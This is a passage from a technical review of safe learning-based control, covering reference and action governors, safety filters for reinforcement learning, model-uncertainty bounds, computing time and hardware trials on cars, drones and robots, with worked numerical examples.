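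The truck also needs sensors for the liquid's surface. The limit applies to a load transfer ratio estimated from the roll angle and roll rate, and it leaves no margin below the value at which the wheels lift.

When the speed or the fill level changes, the governor has to learn again unless it learned D as a function of both from the start. Liu and colleagues learned D this way for trucks that sped up or slowed down. At 30 m/s with a tank 90% full, where they had little data, the governor remained very cautious, which is right provided L is still large enough there.

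### Keeping every model that fits the data

*Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (Nguyen, November 2026) addresses an unknown plant behind a fixed, stable controller. The next output depends on recent outputs and setpoints, through constant but unknown coefficients, and on a disturbance within a known bound. The governor keeps every set of coefficients that could have produced the recorded data.

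Suppose, for example, that the next output is θφ + w, where θ is the one unknown coefficient, φ is a known input and |w| ≤ 0.1. A record with φ = 1 and an output of 0.55 puts θ between 0.45 and 0.65. A second record with φ = 2 and an output of 1.06 narrows this range to between 0.48 and 0.58. For φ = 4, θφ is then between 1.92 and 2.32, and the disturbance can add or subtract up to 0.1. Records with large inputs bound θ most tightly, because the disturbance is smaller relative to θφ.

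The governor propagates this uncertainty over a prediction horizon as a "tube", a sequence of sets that contain all possible outputs, and accepts a setpoint only if the whole tube stays within the limits. The guarantee extends beyond the horizon only if the tube contracts. This requires q, the sum of the nominal model's growth factor and the model uncertainty, to be below 1. If the nominal factor is 0.9 and the uncertainty adds 0.15, then q is 1.05 and the governor can't certify any setpoint, even if the real plant is stable.

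Nguyen proves that if the condition holds and the start is certified, the old setpoint is always available and the limits hold at the sampling instants. The proof does not show that the plant will reach the requested setpoint. A separate version allows for bounded sensor noise.

Nguyen also measured where the caution comes from. Longer records reduced the disagreement between the models that fit the data, but at the limit and prediction step the paper reports, most of the gap between the tube and the real plant's range came from propagating the uncertainty. A tube can contain outputs that no single model with fixed coefficients would produce. In such a case, much of the excess caution comes from the calculation, and more data would not remove it.

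### Bounds that hold with high probability

For nonlinear plants, a hard bound on the model error is often unavailable. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. For each state variable i, they keep all models f that satisfy

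|fᵢ(z) − μᵢ(z)| ≤ √βᵢ sᵢ(z)

for every pair z of state and action. Here μᵢ is the prediction, sᵢ its standard deviation, and the factor √βᵢ sets the width of the band:

√βᵢ = Bᵢ + √(ln det(I + Kᵢ/σ²) + 2 ln(m/δ))

The determinant term depends on the data through Kᵢ, a matrix of similarities between the recorded points. Here σ is the noise level and m is the number of state variables. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true plant stays inside the band at every update. The vehicle follows only plans that are safe for every model in the band and end in a known safe set.

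That probability applies to the entire run. A guarantee for each step separately would be much weaker. With half-second steps, a failure probability of one in a thousand per step would mean about seven failures an hour. Making δ small increases √βᵢ only modestly because δ enters through a logarithm. Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds at most 2.2.

The harder requirement is to know Bᵢ, a bound on the size of the unknown function in a norm that penalises irregularity. If the engineer guesses it too low, the band may not contain the true plant, and the stated probability is wrong.

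To learn quickly, the planner picks a trajectory that would reach an informative state under at least one of the remaining models. The vehicle either reaches that state and collects the data, or deviates from the trajectory, which shows that the model was wrong. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the vehicle learns enough for nearly optimal performance in finite time, without returning to its starting point between attempts. They tested the method on car racing and drone flight.

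### When an update makes the old setpoint unsafe

In these set-based methods, the set of possible models never grows, which makes learning compatible with the usual safety proofs. Prajapat and colleagues apply all the earlier bands as well as the newest one, so an update can only remove models, and a plan that was safe for all the old models is safe for those that remain. Liu and colleagues' bound on D likewise only falls, and Nguyen keeps the set of models fixed during operation.

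Many adaptive controllers instead replace one best-fit model with another. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, from October 2026, examines how this affects a reference governor. Suppose the output must not exceed 1, and the model predicts a steady output equal to the setpoint. The governor applies a setpoint of 0.99 on the way to the desired 1.5. New data then change the model, which now predicts a steady output of 1.25 times the setpoint. Holding the setpoint at 0.99 would therefore lead to an output of 1.24, which is above the limit. The standard rule can choose only setpoints between 0.99 and 1.5, and all of them are too high.

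The proposed repair searches a wide range of setpoints directly. In the example, it would lower the setpoint to 0.8, the highest value that the new model allows. If no setpoint satisfies all the predicted limits, the governor minimises the sum of the squared violations plus a small penalty for distance from the desired setpoint.

The repair worked in simulations of a simple linear plant, a nonlinear oscillator and a fluid-flow equation with 100 states, only some of which the controller could measure. But there is no proof that the limits hold or that the loop is stable. The repair restores safety only according to the latest model, so if the true factor in the example were 1.4, a setpoint of 0.8 would still lead to an output of 1.12. The governor also predicts 200 steps ahead as if the controller's gains were fixed, although they change with the model.

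### Too cautious or wrong?

One objection to robust bounds is that they are either unrealistically narrow or too cautious to be useful. In the cruise-control example, a bound of 1.5 m/s² on the leading car's braking is too narrow, because cars can brake harder than that. Widening it to 4 m/s² leaves no safe states, because the following car is limited to braking at 3 m/s² and could not stop the gap from shrinking.

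However, this happens only because in the model the leading car can keep braking after it has stopped, until it is driving backwards. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the leading car actually stops within 50 m at 4 m/s², and the following car within 66.7 m at 3 m/s², so a gap of about 17 m plus the 2 m minimum is enough. The 2021 model already has the information needed to calculate this, because its state includes the following car's speed as well as the relative speed. The choice between a useless bound and a false one therefore arises partly because the model is crude. Nguyen's result on propagation also supports this conclusion.

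When the plant is unknown, data reduce the caution needed, but every method with a proof still assumes some number, whether a rate of change, a steepness, a noise level or the size of a function. Some of these assumptions are easier to defend than others. An engineer may know from an actuator's design how fast its error can drift, but the steepness of a truck's response at 80 sampled points is weak evidence of its steepness elsewhere.

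Data can also expose a bad assumption. If no set of coefficients fits Nguyen's records within the assumed disturbance bound, either the bound or the form of the model is wrong. A fit is much weaker evidence that both are right, because months of calm city traffic can be consistent with a bound of 1.5 m/s² without showing whether it holds in an emergency stop.

A car can at least check for that stop while driving by estimating the leading car's deceleration at every step. Li and colleagues chose the 3 m/s² limit for comfort, so a car that detects harder braking ahead could drop it. If it then braked at the available 7 m/s² while the leading car braked at 4 m/s², the closing speed would fall by 3 m/s every second, and a closing speed of 6 m/s would again use up only 6 m of the gap.

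## Training a policy behind a governor or filter

A learning algorithm can explore on a real plant if a governor or filter corrects its unsafe actions. The safety proof holds for any proposed action, so it also holds while the policy changes. But the plant responds to the corrected action, so the algorithm may attribute the result to a proposed action that never reached the plant.

### The learning loop

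Every time step of training has four parts:

1. The policy reads the state x and proposes an action u₁, which is sometimes random.
2. The governor applies the closest safe action u.
3. The plant moves to the next state x⁺, and the learner receives the reward R(x, u).
4. The learner stores the step and uses it to update the policy, at once or in a batch.

In 2021 Li and colleagues combined an action governor with neural-fitted Q-learning, in which a neural network represents the Q-values. After each step, the algorithm computes a new estimate for the proposed action:

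Q(x, u₁) = (1 − α)Q̃(x, u₁) + α(R(x, u) + γ max Q̃(x⁺, u′))

Here Q̃ is the network's current estimate, γ discounts future rewards, and α sets how far the estimate moves. The maximum is over all actions u′ that the learner can propose, which form a fixed grid. The governor can apply any value between the grid points. At the end of each training episode, the algorithm fits the network to the stored estimates.

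### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the car is 7 m behind the leading car and closing at 4 m/s. The learner proposes +2 m/s², and the governor makes the car coast instead. The learner could record this step in any of these ways:

| Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|
| Proposed (+2 m/s²) | Reward for coasting |
| Proposed (+2 m/s²) | Reward for coasting, minus a penalty for the correction |
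| Executed (0 m/s²) | Reward for coasting |

Li and colleagues store the proposed action with the unchanged reward, so to the learner the governor is part of the plant. They argue that this lets the learner try every action, which may help it converge to the best policy. The drawback is that all proposals from 0 to +2 lead to coasting and earn the same value, so the data give the learner no reason to prefer the safe proposal of 0 to the unsafe +2.

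A penalty for the correction breaks this tie. Fang and colleagues subtract from the reward a large number M times the distance between the proposed and the applied action. In the example, the penalty is 2M for proposing +2, M for proposing +1, and zero for proposing 0. The penalty also applies at the step that caused the problem, whereas a penalty for a violation can arrive when the car is already braking.

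If the learner can propose any action, even a very large M leaves the best driving behaviour unchanged, because the learner can avoid the penalty by proposing the action that the governor would have applied. On a coarse grid, that action may not be available. For example, if the learner can propose only whole numbers and the governor corrects 0 to −0.4, proposing 0 incurs a penalty of 0.4M and proposing −1 incurs none. A large M then makes the car brake harder than it needs to.

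Fang and colleagues describe this penalty but test a different learning method. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) reports other experiments that support the penalty. Agents trained with a proportional penalty often outperformed those trained with a constant penalty or none, and tests on a real quadrotor confirmed the pattern.

Storing the executed action gives a true record of the plant, because coasting in this state did lead to this reward and next state. The record stays valid if an engineer later replaces the governor. But it contains no data on +2, so the network has to extrapolate the value of +2. If that value is too high, the learner will keep proposing +2, and no data will correct the mistake.

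### Projection and the best safe policy

Gros and colleagues analyse Q-learning of this kind, where the estimates are reliable only for safe actions. They use a short proof by contradiction to argue for choosing the safe action with the best Q-value instead of the one closest to the proposed action. If Q is exact for all safe actions, a better safe policy would have to choose, in at least one state, a safe action with a better Q-value than the best safe action, which is impossible.

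Choosing the action with the highest predicted value and then projecting it onto the safe set does not guarantee the best safe action. Suppose the safe actions run from −2 to 0, and the best of them is −1.5. The network predicts a higher value at +1, which is outside this range, where there are no data. The learner proposes +1 and the filter returns 0, although −1.5 would have been better. If the action with the highest predicted value is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged and the result is optimal.

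The learner must restrict its search to safe actions both when it acts and when it computes its learning target, or the target will include the value of an action the filter would never allow. SARSA, a variant of Q-learning whose target uses the action taken next, needs no such change to its target.

This result does not count against the method of Li and colleagues, where Q describes the plant together with its governor. The value of proposing +1 is then the value of whatever the governor does in response, so the learner is right to search over all proposals. The problem arises when the two methods are mixed, by storing executed actions but searching over all actions.

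Markgraf and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the optimal values are the same whether the filter counts as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The choice therefore does not affect how good the best policy is, but it can affect whether training finds it. In both cases, a small safe set limits the result because the policy can't learn to use the states that the filter excludes.

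### Where the gradient disappears

When actions are continuous, searching for the action with the highest Q-value at every step can be slow. Actor-critic algorithms avoid this search by training two networks, a critic that estimates the long-run value and an actor that serves as the policy. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the actor's parameters to increase the critic's estimate.

A filter can remove this direction. At 7 m and 4 m/s, every proposal between 0 and +2 makes the car coast, so a proposal slightly below +2 has the same effect as +2 and the gradient is zero. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

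When there are several actuators, part of the gradient survives. In the example of two motors that share 1 unit of power, the filter maps the proposals (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8) to the same action, (0.5, 0.5). Raising both proposals equally has no effect, but shifting power from one motor to the other does. Gros and colleagues derive the correct gradient for a deterministic policy behind such a filter:

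∇J = E[∇π · P · ∇A]

J is the expected performance. The first factor, ∇π, is the effect of the policy's parameters on its proposal, and ∇A is the effect of the executed action on the long-run value. The matrix P between them describes how the executed action responds to the proposal. If the filter does not intervene, P is the identity matrix. If it does and the limits are linear, P keeps only the directions that run along the boundary of the safe set. For the two motors:

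P = ½ × [1 −1; −1 1]

Suppose the value rises by 1 per unit of power in the first motor and by 0.2 in the second. The product P∇A is (0.4, −0.4), so the update shifts power from the second motor to the first. An algorithm that left out P would use (1, 0.2) and raise both proposals. The filter would cancel the excess in this state, but the uncorrected gradient is still biased because the same parameters also set the policy's actions in other states, where the filter may not intervene.

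A curved boundary also weakens the surviving part. If the safe actions form a disc of radius 1 and the proposal lies 2 units from its centre, moving the proposal sideways moves the executed action only half as far.

The car has a single action, so no direction runs along the boundary, and P is zero whenever the governor intervenes. The formula is correct here, but if the best action at 7 m were to brake at 1.5 m/s², a policy that proposes +2 m/s² would receive no signal to move towards it. Random exploration helps only if some proposals land in the safe range. If proposals have a mean of +1 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², about 2% fall below zero.

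Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of building the filter into an actor-critic algorithm. If the filter is part of the environment, the learning algorithm stays unchanged and keeps any guarantees it had, but the critic has to learn from data that unsafe proposals all have the same value. If the filter is the last layer of the policy, the algorithm differentiates through the filter's optimisation, which takes more computation and produces the exact zeros of the matrix P. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. This is probably because a critic that learns the flat region from data never fits it perfectly, so some slope remains.

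Penalties help whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. For the car, a penalty of M per unit of correction gives the learner a constant slope from +2 down to 0. When the filter is part of the policy, the designer can add a similar term to the policy's training objective. With suitable remedies of this kind, the filter-in-policy version matched or outperformed the improved filter-in-environment version across a range of tasks.

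### Cruise control

The 2021 study by Li and colleagues was the first to demonstrate learning behind an action governor. The learner had to keep a headway time of 1.5 s behind a leading car, within limits of 1 s and 2 s. The leading car followed randomly chosen 30-second pieces of FTP75, the city driving profile used to set the governor's disturbance bound. Li and colleagues ran the training 20 times with the governor and 20 times without it.

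Without the governor, the car often broke the limits at the start of training and still did so occasionally afterwards. With the governor, it never broke them during training or in the validation run.

The initial rate was high by design, because the starting policy aimed for a headway of 2.5 s, half a second above the limit. The comparison therefore shows that a governor can handle a policy whose target exceeds the limit, but not how often a sensible starting policy would fail.

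Li and colleagues also report faster learning with the governor, but part of the improvement comes from the governor directly raising the reward. At speeds of 5 m/s or more, the reward was minus the squared deviation of the headway from 1.5 s, so the starting policy's target of 2.5 s gives −1 per step. The governor keeps the headway between 1 s and 2 s, which limits the penalty to 0.25 per step even before the policy has learned anything.

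### Soft landing with an unknown mass

In 2022 Li and colleagues simulated a spring-mounted tool tray that an actuator could pull towards a work station but couldn't push back. The tray's mass could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 kg, and an unmeasured force of up to 1 N acted on it. Its speed had to stay at or below 5 m/s, and at or below 0.5 m/s when it touched the station.

The first tests used a frozen policy. In one, the unmeasured force always pushed at full strength in the direction of motion, and the policy broke the limits without the governor but not with it. Li and colleagues then ran the policy behind the governor in 500 simulations with random masses and forces, again without a violation.

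Next, the policy had to learn to adapt to a new mass of 1.3 kg and a station moved from 5 m to 5.5 m. Over 20 training runs, the learner without a governor broke the limits less and less often, but some violations remained after training. The learner with the governor never broke them.

The governor's safe set already allows for any mass up to 1.5 kg, but the speed limit depends on the station's position. A governor still set to 5 m would slow the tray down in the wrong place, and the policy can't learn to compensate. The governor must therefore get the new position from another source.

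*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents a method for adjusting safety constraints automatically. The method predicts conditions such as traffic density and tightens the constraints when the predicted risk is higher. It also tightens them when conditions are likely to change faster than the system has recently adapted. In a simulated motorway merge, this led to fewer violations than fixed constraints did, with competitive rewards. However, the simulator supplied the current conditions directly, while a real car would have to estimate them.

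### Learning a model behind a governor

A learner can also improve a model of the plant and derive its controller from that. Fang and colleagues do this with a Koopman model, which describes a nonlinear plant by linear equations in a larger set of variables, called observables. Their plant is:

x₁⁺ = x₁ + x₂

x₂⁺ = x₂ + u + sin(10x₁)

The governor treats the sine term as an unknown disturbance between −1 and 1, so its guarantee does not depend on the learned model. The learner starts with a linear model that leaves the term out. It updates the model after every step, and each update gives a new controller.

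The observables are x₁, x₂, sin(10x₁) and sin(10x₁ + 10x₂). The last one equals the next value of sin(10x₁), which the model could not predict without it. As learning went on, the average cost fell and levelled off, with no violations. The state oscillated around its target under the original linear controller and stayed much closer to it under the learned one.

This was an easy learning problem because the list of observables already contained the unknown term, so the learner only had to find its coefficient. With a real machine, an engineer would rarely know that the missing term is a sine, let alone that its argument is 10x₁.

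The experiment also shows that a learned model depends on which action is stored. Fang and colleagues fit the model to the proposed actions. Suppose the controller proposes 8 and the governor cuts this to the limit of 6. Apart from the sine term, x₂ rises by 6, so in the data the plant appears to respond to only three-quarters of a command. The fitted model therefore describes the plant and governor together, whereas storing the executed action would give a model of the plant alone.

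One of the plotted comparisons is listed as starting from x₁ = 14 and x₂ = 6, but no allowed input can keep x₁ within its limit of 20 from there. By the equations above, x₁ is 20 after one step, and even u = −6, the lowest input allowed, leaves x₂ at 0.98, so x₁ reaches 20.98 one step later. Either the run started elsewhere or it broke the limit. The learning result doesn't depend on this run, because training restarted every 20 steps from a random state in the safe set.

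### What a simulation can add to a proof

If a simulation uses the same model and disturbance bounds as the proof, any constraint violation must come from a mistake in the proof, the safe set or the software. Such runs are still worthwhile, because these mistakes are common and the proof doesn't cover the software. They can't show that the model is wrong, because the simulated plant is built from that model.

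If each of the 500 soft-landing runs had the same independent chance of a violation, seeing none would put that chance below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to disturbances drawn in the same way, and random disturbances are rarely the dangerous ones. If a disturbance is equally likely to take any value in its range at each step, independently of earlier steps, the chance that it stays in the top tenth for ten steps in a row is one in ten billion. The single run with a force that always pushed in the worst direction is a better test of sustained disturbances than the other 500.

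Simulations are most informative about whether the policy learns anything useful, which the proofs do not cover. In the car-following model, a governor that always braked fully would never break the limit from a safe start, but no policy could learn to drive with it in place. The reward curves in these studies therefore deserve more attention than the violation counts of zero.

### AutoSafe: blending instead of switching

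Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, argue that abrupt corrections disrupt learning. When a filter switches to a backup controller, the executed action no longer depends on the policy at all, and the policy gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. Their system, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions instead:

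u = (1 − λ)u₁ + λu_safe

The safe action comes from a simple linear controller. The weight λ depends on a safety margin Δ, which is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 on its edge:

λ = (e^{p(1−Δ)} − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The number p sets how late the safe controller takes over. AutoSafe learns p along with the policy, keeping it between 1 and 25.

| Margin Δ | λ with p = 1 | λ with p = 5 | λ with p = 25 |
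|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.000004 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AutoSafe multiplies the gradient that reaches the policy's own action by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.38, 62% of the gradient remains, whereas a switch passes on all of it or none. Random exploration shrinks by the same factor, so the plant behaves more predictably near the edge. The disadvantage is that AutoSafe also changes actions that were already safe, which an action governor would leave alone.

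Cao and colleagues motivate the formula with a probability argument. Suppose that, after an allowance for randomness, the policy's action falls 0.1 short of the required margin and the safe action exceeds it by 0.3. The smallest sufficient weight is then 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. These quantities are hard to estimate during learning, so AutoSafe uses the exponential formula, which has a similar shape but does not keep the probability bound.

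The AutoSafe experiments cover four simulated tasks with five random seeds each. The table gives the average return, with the number of violations in brackets. The unfiltered learner is soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that AutoSafe and the hard switch also use.

| Task | No filter | Hard switch | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 479 (74) | 385 (0) | 478 (0) |
| Regulating blood glucose | −155 (24) | −124 (0) | −131 (0) |
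| Flying a quadrotor to a target | 0.6 (2,437) | 17.5 (50) | 741 (0) |
| Walking on uneven ground | 602 (1,896) | 1,881 (0.2) | 2,015 (0) |

The quadrotor result is striking, but AutoSafe's lead over the hard switch in the walking task is not, because its returns there had a standard deviation of 758, several times the size of that lead.

By default, the hard switch waited until the margin reached zero. In a sampled system this can be one step too late, which may explain its 50 violations with the quadrotor. A designer could make it switch earlier, but it would then intervene more often. AutoSafe starts earlier by design, but its final takeover also happens at zero margin, so the safe controller's proof does not guarantee the absence of violations seen in the experiments.

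A filter based on barrier functions did badly in the same comparison, with 877 violations on the quadrotor task. Its barrier functions measured only the distance to each limit, so for a position limit they ignored speed, as h = Δs − 2 does for the car. Cao and colleagues say that the filter's optimisation often had no solution near the edge of the safe set. The result is weak evidence about barrier filters whose functions account for speed and actuator limits.

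AutoSafe also learned on a physical cart-pole. A small Raspberry Pi computer ran the policy 50 times a second, and a remote workstation updated the policy's parameters from time to time. Over three runs, the policy improved while the cart-pole stayed safe, and λ fell as training went on.

### Does a filter slow learning down?

The table suggests that the effect of the hard switch depends on the task. On the cart-pole, the learner did worse with the switch than with no filter, but on uneven ground the switch roughly tripled the return. A robot that keeps falling over collects little useful experience of walking, so a filter that keeps it upright gives it better data. The cart-pole learner did well without a filter, and the switch mostly hindered it.

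Cao and colleagues isolated the second effect by changing only the target. The safe controller always steered the cart towards 0 m, while the task was to balance the pole with the cart at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m, all well within the 0.5 m limit. With the hard switch and a target of 0.1 or 0.2 m, interventions became less frequent at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps. At the same time, the critic's error rose sharply and learning stalled. AutoSafe kept reducing the weight of the safe controller in all three cases, and it learned a higher p when the task's target was farther from the safe controller's.

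The task itself was safe, but the backup controller caused a conflict by driving the cart toward 0 m. An action governor with a large safe set would not have needed to push the cart back from 0.2 m. The experiment is good evidence against switching frequently to a backup that has a different goal. It is weaker evidence against filters that make the smallest possible correction, although those have the vanishing gradient problem.

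### Running the policy without its filter

A policy that has trained safely behind a governor for a long time may still be unsafe without it. How well the policy would do alone depends partly on which action the learner stored. Behind a governor without a penalty, a policy that proposes +2 m/s² at 7 m and 4 m/s does exactly as well as one that proposes 0. If an engineer removes the governor, the first policy accelerates, and one step later no braking can prevent a violation.

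Penalizing corrections gives the policy a reason to propose safe actions itself. But the policy still makes errors, and without the filter an error can take the plant to a state that the filter had always prevented, so the policy has no experience of recovering from it. Storing executed actions has a similar weakness. Gros and colleagues point out that the learned Q may have its optimum outside the safe set, so the constraint has to stay in place after learning.

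Falling intervention rates, such as the decline of λ on the physical cart-pole, show that the policy relies on its filter less often, but not what would happen without the filter in the remaining cases. A filter that intervenes once an hour might be correcting a harmless overshoot or preventing a crash.

A more direct test would be to switch off the filter in simulation, start from the same states and count the violations. In the cruise-control study, Li and colleagues ran the policy trained behind the governor only with the governor in place. In their 2022 paper, they say that the trained policies need the governor to guarantee safety. Even if a policy committed few violations without the governor, that would be only statistical evidence of safety, and it would hold only until the policy was next updated.

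## Computing time and tests on machines and with people

The safety proofs assume that each correction arrives in time and that the machine responds as the model predicts. Computing times and hardware trials test these assumptions, and trials with drivers show whether people can work with the corrections.

### The time budget

Within one control step, the computer must read the sensors, estimate the state, run the policy, compute the correction and send the command. Computations that don't depend on the current state can be done beforehand and take as long as necessary. Oh and colleagues trained the networks in their motor-racing filter for over three weeks, and the finished filter ran 30 times a second.

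In the 2021 cruise-control study by Li and colleagues, the action governor's solving time averaged about 30 ms on a desktop computer with a 3.5 GHz processor, or 6% of the 500 ms step. The solver slowed training to an average of about 130 s per episode.

Even a solution that arrives after 30 ms is slightly late, because the model assumes that the new command starts at the moment of measurement. If the old command is full acceleration at 3 m/s² and the new one is full braking, the 30 ms delay leaves the car 0.18 m/s faster at the end of the step than predicted. With the leading car braking at 1.5 m/s² and a predicted closing speed of 6 m/s, the following car then needs about 0.8 m more room. The governor can avoid this by using the present step to compute the next command from a predicted state. The command then starts on time, but the prediction has to cover two steps of disturbances instead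 of one.

### A network in place of the solver

Li and colleagues' 2022 network imitates a governed policy. They timed it in 500 simulated soft landings with random starting states and disturbances, and it cut online computing time by over 95% on average. In the run they plot, the tray followed its target position and landed softly, much as it did with the exact governor.

Besides lacking the strict guarantee, the network fits only the policy it was trained to imitate, because it replaces the policy as well as the governor. If the policy keeps learning, someone has to retrain the network after every update.

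Schoellig and colleagues list two ways for imitated controllers to satisfy constraints despite their errors: robustness margins and projection. A robustness margin tightens the constraints enough to absorb the imitation error, which requires a bound on that error at every state. Projection corrects the network's action whenever it is unsafe. For an action governor, testing the action takes only a few matrix multiplications, but correcting it requires running the solver again. The average computing time would stay low, but the maximum would not change unless a known backup action can replace the solver.

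### Thousands of predictions at once

A reference governor for a nonlinear plant usually simulates the plant with one candidate setpoint after another. To allow for random disturbances as well, it must repeat each simulation many times. In *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor*, Ossareh, Shayne and Chevalier (2025) run these simulations in parallel.

To use parallel hardware, the governor tests 32 evenly spaced values of κ, the fraction of the requested change that it allows. The usual bisection doesn't suit such hardware because each simulation has to wait for the result of the one before. The governor runs every value against every disturbance scenario and applies the largest κ that satisfies the limits in all of them.

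The test plant was a simulated hydrogen fuel cell for cars. When the demand for current rises suddenly, the cell can run short of oxygen, so the ratio of oxygen supplied to oxygen used had to stay at or above 1.9. The governor met this limit with 8,192 scenarios, which required 262,144 simulations per decision, each covering up to about ten seconds into the future.

A graphics processor was up to about 1,000 times faster than a single processor core, and it was faster than a 16-core processor when there were more than five scenarios. Its computing time rose in steps as scenarios were added, because it runs the simulations in batches of 600 to 700 scenarios on a desktop computer and about 300 on a laptop. There was no significant speed-up with a single scenario, as in the classical reference governor.

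The hardware could update the setpoint every 50 ms with 512 scenarios or every 100 ms with 1,024. That is fast enough for many machines, but the demonstration used 8,192 scenarios. The guarantee is statistical, and using more scenarios strengthens it. If a setpoint passes 512 random scenarios, the chance that a new scenario would break the limit is below about 1.3% with 95% confidence, allowing for the choice among 32 values. With 8,192 scenarios, the figure is 0.08%. Both figures hold only if real disturbances follow the distribution the engineer chose. Ossareh and colleagues also have no proof that an admissible setpoint will exist at the next step, although they always found one in their simulations.

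### Racing cars, small and large

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of a predictive filter on a miniature remote-controlled car. To the authors' knowledge, this was the first experiment with such a filter on a complex and highly dynamic nonlinear system. Racing is a hard test because the tyres work near their limits, where simple models of a car fail, so the filter's model includes the sideways forces on the tyres. The filter's backup plans must end in a set of safe states near the centre line of the track.

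In tests with human drivers and with a neural network that had learned to drive by imitation, the filter kept the car on the track during aggressive manoeuvres.

The experiments also required a change that the safety proof does not. At the edge of the track, the command can flicker between the driver's input and the filter's. Tearle and colleagues therefore penalise rapid changes along the whole backup plan:

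minimise ‖u₁ − a(0)‖²_W + ‖Δa(0)‖²_R + … + ‖Δa(N−1)‖²_R

Here u₁ is the driver's command, a(0), …, a(N−1) are the planned actions, and each Δa is the change from the previous action. They choose W much larger than R, so the driver's command still has priority. For example, if W is 100 times R and the driver moves a control from 0 to 1, the filter applies about 0.99, provided the rest of the plan can hold that value. The filter therefore changes safe commands slightly to make the ride smoother. The constraints are the same, so the safety proof still holds.

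*Chronos and CRS* (2022) implements the same kind of filter, with the same penalty, on another miniature car. It plots simulated and real trajectories together for six control pipelines. Comparing the two directly checks the model that a proof relies on.

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tests a learned filter on a drive-by-wire car with a motor at each wheel. The filter shared control with a person in a racing task on a closed course. Nobody can compute the exact safe set for such a car, so the paper measures the filter's accuracy against a larger neural network with more training. This comparison misses any error where both networks classify the same unsafe state as safe.

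### When a margin hides a failed assumption

A trial can end without a collision because the theorem's assumptions held, or because they failed but the safety margin was large enough to cover the error. We can't tell which happened from the collision count alone.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* tested a ground robot that drove at constant speed through ten random obstacle layouts, with all computation on board. The best planner without a filter succeeded in seven layouts, and the purely geometric planners in at most four. With the filter, the learned safety value occasionally fell slightly below zero, where the theory no longer guarantees safety. The robot still did not collide, because the filter treated the obstacles as larger than they were. This is a good result for everyday use, but the negative values show that the model, the measurements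 or the learned value was slightly wrong.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tests a policy that was trained with a filter and then run without one, which the cruise-control study did not do. Three or five small quadrotors crossed a room containing stacks of buckets. The stacks had a radius of 16 cm, but the policy treated it as 30 cm. In four of 18 flights, a drone entered this enlarged zone, although no propeller came within 3 cm of a bucket. In a tight layout, two drones touched because the policy steered them towards the same place. The policy violated the limits it was given in 22% of flights, but with so few flights the true rate could be from about 6% to 48%.

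### Disturbances that the model left out

*LEAP-CBF* (2026) deliberately tests the disturbance assumption. A four-legged robot had to pass four waypoints while avoiding a small drone. In training, the simulated drone flew straight at constant speed, but in the trials the real one turned towards the robot at random moments. In one encounter, a filter based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability let the robot collide with the drone, while the paper's own filter avoided it. The paper's filter also did best overall, with the reachability filter second. The collision is consistent with reachability theory, whose guarantees cover only motion within the model, but it shows how quickly other motion can cause a failure.

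Another option is to keep correcting the model during the flight. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026) checks 250,000 candidate values for the horizontal force on a drone against its last three steps of motion and uses the best fit. The researchers flew a small quadrotor past a cylindrical obstacle, first in wind and then with a swinging load that continually changed the force. The filter kept the drone safe with the load attached. The researchers then cut the rope in flight to change the dynamics abruptly. Using only the best fit saves computing time, but it protects against only one candidate force, not all those that fit the data about equally well.

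*Policy Library CBF* (2026) tested its filter on a real quadrotor in two flights, one among 10 virtual obstacles and the other among 12. The quadrotor reached 11 waypoints in each flight. The filter simulated several fallback manoeuvres in parallel, each 1.5 s ahead. The flights tested the drone's real dynamics and the filter's speed, but not obstacle detection, because software supplied the obstacles' exact positions and velocities. Two flights also give little evidence of reliability. Even if neither had a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level.

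### Robots with arms and legs

The reference governor of Schperberg and colleagues is fast because it only looks up stored points. The arm's controller ran 40 times a second, the most its motors allowed, and the leg policy ran 50 times a second. In the main hardware trial, the robot and a person carried a wooden plank together, including over an obstacle, and the robot followed the person's pushes and pulls.

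The plank trial was more a test of the robot's compliance than of the governor, because the hand had no target position to overshoot. The only evidence for the governor is one example trajectory, shown with and without it. But the trial also measured how closely the hand followed the commanded velocity, and the governor's admissible set is computed as if the hand followed it exactly. Over more than 25 s, the mean squared error was below 0.005 m²/s² in each direction, which means a root-mean-square error of at most about 7 cm/s. An engineer could use such measurements to choose a margin for the governor's limits.

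Zhang and colleagues ran their learned filter on a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The filter acted 50 times a second, but the robot's laser scanner delivered only ten scans a second, so the filter reused each scan until the next one arrived. An obstacle approaching at 1 m/s can move 10 cm between scans. They call their demonstrations on the robot qualitative and list the missing safety statistics and unmeasured delays as limitations, so the trial shows that the filter can run on a humanoid but not how often it prevents harm.

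### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in operational use on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014. It monitors a human pilot, and if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In the terms used for learned controllers, it is a switch to a fixed backup manoeuvre.
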